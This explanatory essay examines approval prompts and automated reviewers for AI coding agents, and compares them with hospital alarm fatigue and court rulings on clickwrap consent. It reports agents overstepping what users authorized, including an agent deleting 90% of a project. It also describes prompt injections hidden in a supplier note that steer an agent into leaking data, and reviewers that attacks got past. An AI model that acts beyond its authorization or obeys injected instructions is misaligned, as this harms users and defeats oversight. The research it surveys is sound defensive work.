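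Some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt under broad standing rules, which Claude Code suspends only during automated review. Even perfect grading therefore wouldn't establish that people had clicked "Allow" on them, and part of the difference could come from comparing automated review with no review at all. The tester experiment, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence because people and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

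### Public reports of lost and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

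User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. About six reports involved both.

Some of the uninformative prompts showed commands that were too complicated to follow. In one, Codex had to replace a single word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and then searched it. Others were short but didn't show what the script would do, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`, like the earlier prompt for `setup.sh`.

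Automatic approval can also stay on after the task it was meant for. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. The reports fit this explanation but can't show how often this happens, because they leave out the far larger number of sessions in which automatic approval did no harm. People may also be less willing to post about a disaster if they clicked "Allow" themselves, which would make the count of uninformative prompts too low.

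The same selection affects how severe the reported harm is. Among the incidents and attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover, while Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of episodes did no irreversible damage. People are more likely to post publicly about a wiped drive than about an agent that ignored their formatting rules. Tang and colleagues' figure is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use, although their grading model was less accurate on severity than on any other label.

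### What users say about their own clicks

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions and "after that, I stopped caring".

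Yet 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. People usually overstate how careful they are, as the gap between how much they say they read licence terms and how much they are recorded reading them suggests. Salerno and colleagues think the one-third who admitted becoming less careful is probably an underestimate. Claude Code's 97% approval rate doesn't contradict these answers, but the testers' 13.6% catch rate is harder to reconcile with them, even allowing for the fact that the testers had no stake in the project.

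In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so perhaps people are careful only when it matters. But users have to notice that a request is one of these before they can give it more attention.

People's stated limits can also conflict with the rules they write. Of the respondents, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, but a rule that allows every Python command can let the agent do that unless a sandbox or another rule prevents it. The survey and the settings data cover different people, so we can't say how many hold that view and have such a rule.

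In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common safeguard was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, used by 63% of respondents. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not clearly different from the 67% among the rest. Some of these approvals may not be lapses, since approving a familiar action quickly can be reasonable. Still, a company can't assume that engineers who check code carefully also check commands carefully.

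Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Those who delegate more may hear more stories, or they may rely on watching the output instead of reviewing each action. Still, the result makes it less likely that educating users about the dangers would fix approval fatigue.

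Salerno and colleagues warn against software that uses past clicks to learn which actions to approve. A long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and an agent that treats it as a preference would turn the user's inattention into a standing rule.

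## Trials of other ways to ask for approval

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful, so researchers have tried changing how approval is requested. Some let users set limits in advance or showed them more information, and others had a model answer requests for them.

### Rules that users write themselves

People who set rules before a task starts have time to think about them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules stop more overreach than prompts do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven of the actions served the day's goals, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for.

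One group answered a prompt for every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model approved 8 actions itself and referred 10 to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach, of which participants blocked 53.9%. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked 39.6% of the overreach, about 20 points less than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

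Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. If they had approved 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach actions, so their higher approval rate accounts for the whole gap in blocking between the two groups.

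It isn't clear why these people approved prompts more often. People inclined to refuse may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt, but that can't be the whole explanation. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people in this group got a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had been prompted and had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected, but the experiment didn't test this.

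Assignment to the groups was also not fully random. Yan first assigned people at random, but the rules group had only 16 usable participants, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. The gap was 25 points among the 94 people from the first stage, so the later recruits didn't create it. But randomly assigning 94 people to three groups with equal chances would rarely leave a group as small as 16. More people may have dropped out at the rule-setting step, and those who stayed may have differed from people in the other groups.

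Overreach isn't always dangerous. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. The rules group gives better evidence of careless approval. Before the task, people in this group said which kinds of action the assistant should never take, but they later approved 24 of the 56 actions that they had ruled out. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a click that contradicts a considered answer from a few minutes earlier is weak evidence of consent.

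### Showing where an action leads

An action can look harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a normal prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

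Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact transfer and states the combined consequence, which here is that the auditor would receive a file built from raw invoice rows. The user still has to decide whether that breaks the restriction. Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with three other screens. Twenty volunteers used each screen and made 12 decisions apiece, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were dangerous.

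| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.60 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.77 |

The last column shows sensitivity, calculated from these figures with the earlier formula. It rises down the table, so people got better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones and weren't just refusing more of everything.

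The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them tests whether arranging the facts around the consequence helps. Participants approved 39 of 120 dangerous requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. Each set of 120 decisions came from only 20 people, so a few unusually careful participants could have produced this small difference. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues put the ledger's advantage at 7.9 percentage points. But the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer dangerous approvals to 3.8 points more, so there may be no advantage. They also hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

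The 31-point drop from the plain prompt to the ledger is much harder to attribute to chance. Most of that drop (22.5 points) also occurred with the full log, so the information probably mattered more than its arrangement. Neither screen reliably kept people from approving violations that depended on several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

The extra information also takes time to read. At 33 seconds each, fifty prompts would take about 28 minutes, so a product could show this screen only occasionally.

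The software behind the ledger can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on one agent, this cut runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. People judged a different set of trials, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But if the software can already recognize a clear violation, asking the user about it mainly creates a chance that they will approve it by mistake.

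### Why people caught more than Anthropic's testers did

In nearly all of these designs, people caught dangerous requests at several times the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's tester study. The table counts overreach as dangerous and includes only actions that produced a prompt.

| Study and design | Dangerous share of prompts | Prompts per person | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | one prompt per session | sometimes over 50 | 14% |
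| Browser game | 34% | about 10 | about 66% |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 18 | 60% |
| Yan, after users' own rules | 52% | 11 | 33% |
| Yan, chosen by a model | 70% | 10 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 12 | 76% |

One likely reason is that dangerous requests came up every two or three prompts, so people kept looking for the next one.

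The sessions were also short, which left little time for fatigue, but this can't explain most of the difference. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session. Participants in the newer trials also knew that judging requests was their job. Yan's prompts were in plain language, too, and most people can judge "Read your private messages" more easily than a shell command.

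Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the catch rate in Yan's experiment didn't rise with the share of prompts that were overreach. But the three designs also differed in other ways, so frequency may still matter.

If dangerous requests were rare, people might refuse only 3% of harmless ones, since Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. Assuming people could still tell dangerous requests from harmless ones as well as before, a rough estimate from the sensitivity figures is that they would catch about 27% of dangerous requests with the plain prompt and 46% with the ledger, down from 45% and 76%. These lower rates are probably still too high, because people who rarely see a dangerous request would also read less carefully. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

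### Fewer prompts through narrower permissions

Yan suggests offering users narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a single recipient. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, ConLeash, which they describe in *Options, Not Clicks*. An ordinary "Always Allow" click might let an agent search every file on the computer. With ConLeash, the user can allow searches in one folder, and the software asks again if the agent goes outside it.

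Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Permissions they had already given covered 41.9% of the agent's later requests, which therefore needed no prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

People may be more willing to commit to a rule when it has clear limits. Yan's experiment used four broad categories, and few rules decided anything in advance. But the ConLeash trial was small, and it measured which permissions people chose without measuring how well they judged the new prompt when the agent left the folder. Only 3 of the 16 participants said they normally read prompts carefully.

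Participants could also write prohibitions in their own words, such as "never send the w2 file to others". The software enforced 45 of the 48. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

Software could also predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 people answered questions about which personal data an imagined assistant could share. A model trained on these answers predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, but only 66.9% when it had no record of the person's earlier choices. When limited to high-confidence predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but left many decisions unmade.

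Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, which wasn't always what they should have chosen. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that learned this habit would repeat the mistake without giving the user another chance to notice it. Salerno and colleagues' objection to learning from tired clicks therefore applies to mistaken clicks too. Choices were also least consistent in finance, travel and shopping, where a wrong prediction could be expensive.

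### How automated review decides

In Claude Code's automated review, a model judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorized it, rather than predicting what the user would click. As Anthropic described the system in its first engineering post, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model looks again and reasons step by step. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

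Trębacz and colleagues describe a narrower arrangement for Codex, in which the reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, not actions inside it. The published miss rates for the two products vary greatly depending on the test.

| Product | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Claude Code | Artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
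| Claude Code | Artificial attacks, after fixes | 7% |
| Claude Code | The testers' dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code | Real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Claude Code | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

(A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads.) Most of these figures come from the companies that make the reviewers. The "after fixes" figure comes from work with Apollo Research, an outside safety company. Its attacks got past the reviewer 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer.

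The 81% comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested Claude Code independently in early 2026. More than a third of the changes their agents made were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it blocked about 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The tasks were deliberately hard and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since, so the 81% isn't a miss rate for ordinary work. But it does show that automated review can fail badly when the user's instructions are unclear about the limits.

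That fits the reviewer's typical error of taking an earlier remark as permission. The mistake is hard to avoid because the reviewer needs those remarks. When Anthropic tried hiding the user's messages, the reviewer caught more overreach but blocked things that people had plainly requested. So the reviewer must sometimes accept a dangerous action because of what the user said, but people seldom say exactly how much they are allowing. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

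Models can do much better when the permission is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight reviewing systems identical actions with different evidence of authorization, such as a refund before and after someone withdrew the agent's authority to issue it. Two systems agreed with the experts on all 160 cases, while another approved 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. These cases came with a written policy, which an agent doesn't get when a developer casually tells it to "clean this up".

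A reviewer that understands the permission may still not know what a command will do, as in the earlier `setup.sh` example. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace without internet access. A model then judges what happened, and if it rejects the result, the software restores the earlier state. In a test with harmful code hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. A description of observed effects might also make a good prompt for people, but the trial tested this only with a model.

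### Fixed limits against a model's judgement

Some engineers object that a fixed technical limit is more reliable than any reviewer. If an agent has no access to a password, no instruction can make it leak the password. Willison prefers this approach and doubts that a reviewer could recognize every trap. In one example, a software package contains instructions for the agent to download files with a routine-looking command, but the command runs a second package that steals data.

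Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found ways to mislead their reviewer, a model that takes over approvals from the user, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox still limits file and network access when the model handles approvals.

Useful work often needs the access that fixed limits remove. Anthropic says that sandboxes take effort to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration. A simple rule against refunds blocks authorized refunds as well as unauthorized ones. ConLeash combines fixed limits with a model's judgment. Ordinary code enforces the limits, but a model first has to classify each action, and a wrong classification can let a forbidden action through.

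The best arrangement is probably fixed limits around whatever the agent should never touch, with judgement used only for actions that are sometimes acceptable. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own use, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox, so relatively few might need judgement.

### What consent remains when a model approves

When a model approves an action, the user has asked for a task, perhaps set some rules, and agreed to let a model decide the rest, but they haven't consented to that particular action. Deliberately delegating in this way can be valid consent, much as Faden and Beauchamp think a patient can leave treatment decisions to a physician.

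A default is weaker evidence of consent, because the user may never have chosen it. Automated review is now the default mode in Claude Code, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. When the change began in August, users who had set no preference only got a notice. Anthropic promised to email business account administrators before changing their default. Continuing to use an app after a notice doesn't show that the user understood it or agreed.

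Under automated review, the user's ordinary remarks also matter more than before, because a model reads them as evidence of what the user permits. Someone who types "clean up the PR" is describing a job and may not know that the sentence will be used this way. If the model interprets it too broadly, the user never intended to authorize the result, even though the record contains their own words.

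Claude Code still requires a deliberate act in some cases. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Either step is better evidence of consent than a click on another "Allow" button. People in Yan's second group approved 46% of the overreach even though they knew the assistant would ask only when it was unsure.

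## Hospital alarms and alerts that staff learned to ignore

Hospitals had a similar problem long before AI agents existed, and patients have died as a result. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous, and prescribing software shows an alert when an order looks like a mistake. Staff who get too many of these become less responsive to them, which is known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

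### Alarms that are mostly false

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

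Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recorded signals and medical records, and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

So ignoring any one of these alarms was usually harmless, just as approving any one agent request usually is. But in 2010, a patient at another hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

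Some of the noise at UCSF came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer's default alert for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message, but UCSF had changed it to a beep. Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the main causes of excessive alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that manufacturers add to the problem by deliberately setting alarms to go off too readily. It also says that there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and no good evidence of how strongly the number of alarms affects it. The UCSF counts show that staff had reason to discount alarms, but they don't measure how many real emergencies staff missed.

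### Drug alerts and how often clinicians override them

Drug alerts are more like approval prompts, because a clinician can dismiss one with a click. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier findings that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Their own study covered 112 clinicians at community health centers in and around New York, who received 1.27 million care reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while fewer than 1% of the drug alerts were accepted.

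Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. So the number of interruptions within a task and the share that are repeats may matter more than how busy someone is. But these figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show that one person's acceptance falls by 30% when one more reminder appears.

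Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time, which fits poorly with the idea that habituation explains alert fatigue. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial. Perhaps clinicians in New York had already learned to dismiss reminders, so new ones got little attention from the start. Vance and colleagues found that habituation to one computer message can carry over to others that look similar.

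A high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, and neither does a high approval rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% for five years. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, which implies that they accepted about 96% when the patient hadn't. They were probably using what they knew about the patient, since a drug someone has already tolerated is less worrying.

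These alerts were also rare, at no more than about 600 a year. This suggests that people can keep responding to a message for years if it is infrequent and specific to the case they are handling.

Another approach is to make serious alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The table compares this study's results with those of the other two.

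| Alerts | Number | Share accepted, or prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| New York, drug alerts | 326,203 | under 1% |
| New York, care reminders | 1,266,325 | 19% (median clinician) |
| Gene-based painkiller alerts | 2,361 | 63% |
| Three-level system, reminders | 52,146 | 1% |
| Three-level system, warnings | 68,341 | 54% |
| Three-level system, mandatory alerts | 3,427 | 97% |

The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the stronger wording and controls may not fully explain the steep rise. Clinicians may also have complied more often because the problems were more serious.

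### What happens when hospitals cut the number

Hospitals have removed many alarms. A unit at Johns Hopkins cut them from 300 per patient per day to 100, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. A nurse with three patients would still face 300 a day. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical center whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance.

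These results are counts of alarms and clicks, not of patients harmed, so they can't show whether the quieter systems prevented deaths or missed some real emergencies. There is better reason to think having some alerts helps patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that prescribing software has been associated with reductions in medication errors of up to 81% in hospitals, even though clinicians may override more than 90% of alerts.

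Newer technology hasn't solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 found mainly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions. Staff sometimes deliberately disabled the alarms. One proposal is software that learns from each clinician's past responses which alerts to suppress, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found support for this only in single-site studies. Salerno and colleagues' objection to agents that learn from tired clicks also applies to such software.

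### Thirty-nine pills

In July 2013, four months after Drew and colleagues made their recordings, UCSF's children's hospital gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia 39 antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, made the error the center of a book about medical technology (UCSF, 2015).

The electronic order had the right number but the wrong unit for calculating the dose. Staff checked the number and missed the unit, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). The order went to a pharmacist whose job, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, was to approve every medication order for the hospital's young patients. The pharmacist's job is closer to answering an agent's approval prompts than a doctor's is, because the pharmacist reviews actions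 that someone else has proposed.

Each time the software flagged the excessive dose, a person kept it. The Hospitalist attributes this to everyone's trust in the electronic record. The alerts came from the same system, but staff had learned to trust its orders and discount its warnings.

The last check fell to Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. GBH (2016) reports that Levitt thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt then scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the intended dose was 39 pills. But the scan only compared the pills with the order, which was itself wrong, so it gave Levitt a reason to stop worrying without adding any independent evidence. An approval prompt that relies on the agent's description of a command has the same weakness.

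Garcia had a seizure but survived. Wachter mainly blamed the system. In a passage that Longreads reproduced, he argues that most errors come from competent people trying to do the right thing, and that adding layers of protection usually works better than trying to eliminate human error. The case partly supports this, since several trained people failed in a row and replacing any one of them would probably not have fixed much. But an extra layer helps only if it doesn't rely on the same faulty order. It is unclear whether the hospital or Epic, which supplied its records software, faced any penalty.

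### A medicine cabinet in Nashville

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, was treated very differently. In December 2017, she went to collect Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet. The cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, so it didn't appear (University of Florida, 2022). Vaught switched to override mode, which gave access to drugs nobody had ordered for Murphey, typed "VE" again and took the first result. It was vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

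The cabinet displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders, and the words on the vial's cap identified the drug as a paralyzing agent. Vaught missed both, injected the drug and left. Staff found Murphey unresponsive about half an hour later, and she died the next day.

It is hard to say how much of this was fatigue. Vaught was also training a new nurse at the time, so distraction may explain the missed warnings just as well. The override was probably less unusual than it sounds. Other nurses testified that they could use overrides to get around delays while the hospital was upgrading its technology, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error*. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinets' technical problems had ended weeks earlier. WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years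 probation* reports that prosecutors presented the override as a way to get around safeguards.

Vanderbilt fired Vaught in January 2018. Tennessee's nursing board at first decided against discipline, according to a timeline from UT Law CLE, but revoked Vaught's license after the criminal case began. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult. The judge imposed three years of probation and granted judicial diversion, so completing probation would erase the conviction, KFF Health News reported.

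The hospital had told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes, and it didn't report the error to the state as required. It also reached a settlement with the family that barred them from discussing the death publicly. A whistleblower's complaint led to a surprise federal inspection in late 2018. Inspectors found that the hospital's failure to reduce the risk of fatal drug errors had put all its patients in immediate jeopardy, according to the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare contract. Vanderbilt submitted a correction plan without admitting fault, and Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* reports that the plan's acceptance removed the threat.

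A lead investigator for the prosecution testified that Vanderbilt shared some of the responsibility. But the hospital kept its Medicare contract, while Vaught lost her career and was convicted of a crime. She made serious mistakes that had nothing to do with the cabinet, including failing to read the vial and leaving the patient unmonitored. Still, punishing her did nothing to keep another nurse from typing two letters and choosing the wrong drug.

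The companies that make the cabinets did more about that. Omnicell added an option in 2020 that requires five letters for a search, though hospitals must turn it on, and BD made five letters standard in 2022, according to EBSCO. The change makes this kind of mistake harder to make, however tired the nurse is. Kentucky's legislature responded to the case by unanimously passing a bill to give health workers immunity for mistakes on the job. It became law in 2024.

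### Making hospitals manage their alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had begun treating alarm fatigue as an institutional problem before either error. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) reports 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In 36 events, someone had inappropriately turned alarms off. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor. Reporting was mostly voluntary, so these figures can't show how often such events happened or whether they were increasing.

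The alert first recommends that hospital leaders ensure there is a process for managing alarms, list the devices that produce them, and set guidelines for adjusting them to individual patients. The Joint Commission turned these recommendations into a safety goal with two phases. From January 2014, hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. In the second phase, which began in January 2016 according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*, hospitals were expected to put further measures in place.

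The current version of the requirement appears in The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026. Hospitals must consider whether each alarm is needed or adds to alarm fatigue. They must also have written policies on when staff can disable alarms and who may change the settings or turn them off, so telling nurses to pay more attention isn't enough to comply.

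Accreditation rules don't determine who pays when a patient is harmed. US hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a patient may also be able to argue that the hospital itself was negligent in setting up its alarms. To win a claim against the device maker, the patient would usually have to show a defect in the device or its warnings.

It is hard to tell how often such claims succeed over ignored or silenced alarms, partly because private settlements leave no ruling on the legal ground. Relias Media's *Hospital ordered to pay $7.4 million for severe brain injury* describes a 2013 California case about nurses' mistakes that raised questions about patient monitoring. The case may not have involved an alarm, so it doesn't settle who is liable for alarm fatigue.

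Device logs can help a maker defend itself. Philips, which makes patient monitors, describes a complaint that a monitor had failed to signal a cardiac arrest. The log showed 11 alarms, and staff had acknowledged every one. The log is good evidence that the monitor worked, but it doesn't show whether the alarm system as a whole was reasonable, because staff might have acknowledged hundreds of false alarms before those 11. An agent's approval log could protect its maker in the same way.

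### Clinicians and agent users

Clinicians are trained and know that a mistake can kill someone. Many agent users lack comparable training and have less at stake. If clinicians still miss important warnings, we shouldn't expect training or higher stakes to make agent users reliable. This only partly answers the objection that Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands because they had nothing to lose, since the hospital records don't include a catch rate to compare with the testers' 13.6%.

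A drug alert also has software checking a person's decision, and the person can override it by trusting their own judgment. An approval prompt reverses these roles, because the person is supposed to check the software's decision. Override rates for drug alerts are therefore weak evidence of how often people would wrongly approve an agent's action. Garcia's overdose is a better comparison because the pharmacist and the nurse were both checking an order that came to them through the computer.

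Hospitals also employ the people who respond to alarms. They can change the settings, hire more staff, and assign someone to decide which alarms to keep. The Joint Commission's requirements would transfer fairly easily to a company that gives its employees agents, because the company could decide which actions need approval and who may switch the prompts off. Someone using an agent at home has no employer to make these decisions, so most of them fall to the agent's maker.

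In a hospital, the person harmed is usually a patient who never saw the alert. Murphey did not consent to the vecuronium just because Vaught clicked through a warning. With an agent, the person who clicks "Allow" is often also the person harmed, which makes it easier for the agent's maker to claim that the user accepted the risk. But if an employee's agent leaks a customer's records, the customer is in the patient's position, and the employee's click can't count as the customer's consent.

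## Court rulings on when a click counts as agreement

Online companies often argue in court that a customer's click counts as agreement, and US judges have developed a test for when it does. The test comes from contract law, where judges look for assent, the outward sign of agreement. A click can be assent even if the person had no idea what they were agreeing to.

In most of these cases, a customer sues, often on behalf of many others, and the company replies that its terms of use require all disputes to go to private arbitration. The customer says they never agreed to those terms, so a judge has to examine the sign-up screen.

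### Notice and a clear act

The company must show that its website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the customer then did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished four designs for online agreements. With clickwrap, the customer clicks a button or ticks a box to say "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. Scrollwrap also makes the customer scroll through the terms first. With browsewrap, using the site counts as acceptance, and courts consistently refuse to enforce the terms. In a sign-in wrap, the button does something else, such as creating an account, and a notice tells customers that pressing it also means accepting the linked terms. Most of the difficult cases involve sign-in wraps.

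Two early rulings dealt with terms that people could easily miss. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), Netscape had put the notice of its licence terms below a download button, and the court found this inadequate. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat using a website as accepting terms behind a link.

In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the court found that a user had agreed to Uber's terms. The notice was in small type, but the screen was uncluttered and the notice stated that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the court found no agreement. The site, which offered gift cards to collect people's contact details, put its notice in tiny gray type on a busy page and never told people that pressing "Continue" would count as agreeing.

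Katherine Chabolla bought a trial gym subscription from ClassPass for $39 by pressing "Continue" three times and then "Redeem now". Three of the screens linked to the terms, but two of the three judges found that none of those screens had created an agreement. The first screen put the notice below a Facebook button she had no reason to use. The second said "By signing up", but its only button said "Continue". The third didn't explain what pressing "Redeem now" would mean. Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought that someone who had seen three notices and kept clicking had plainly agreed.

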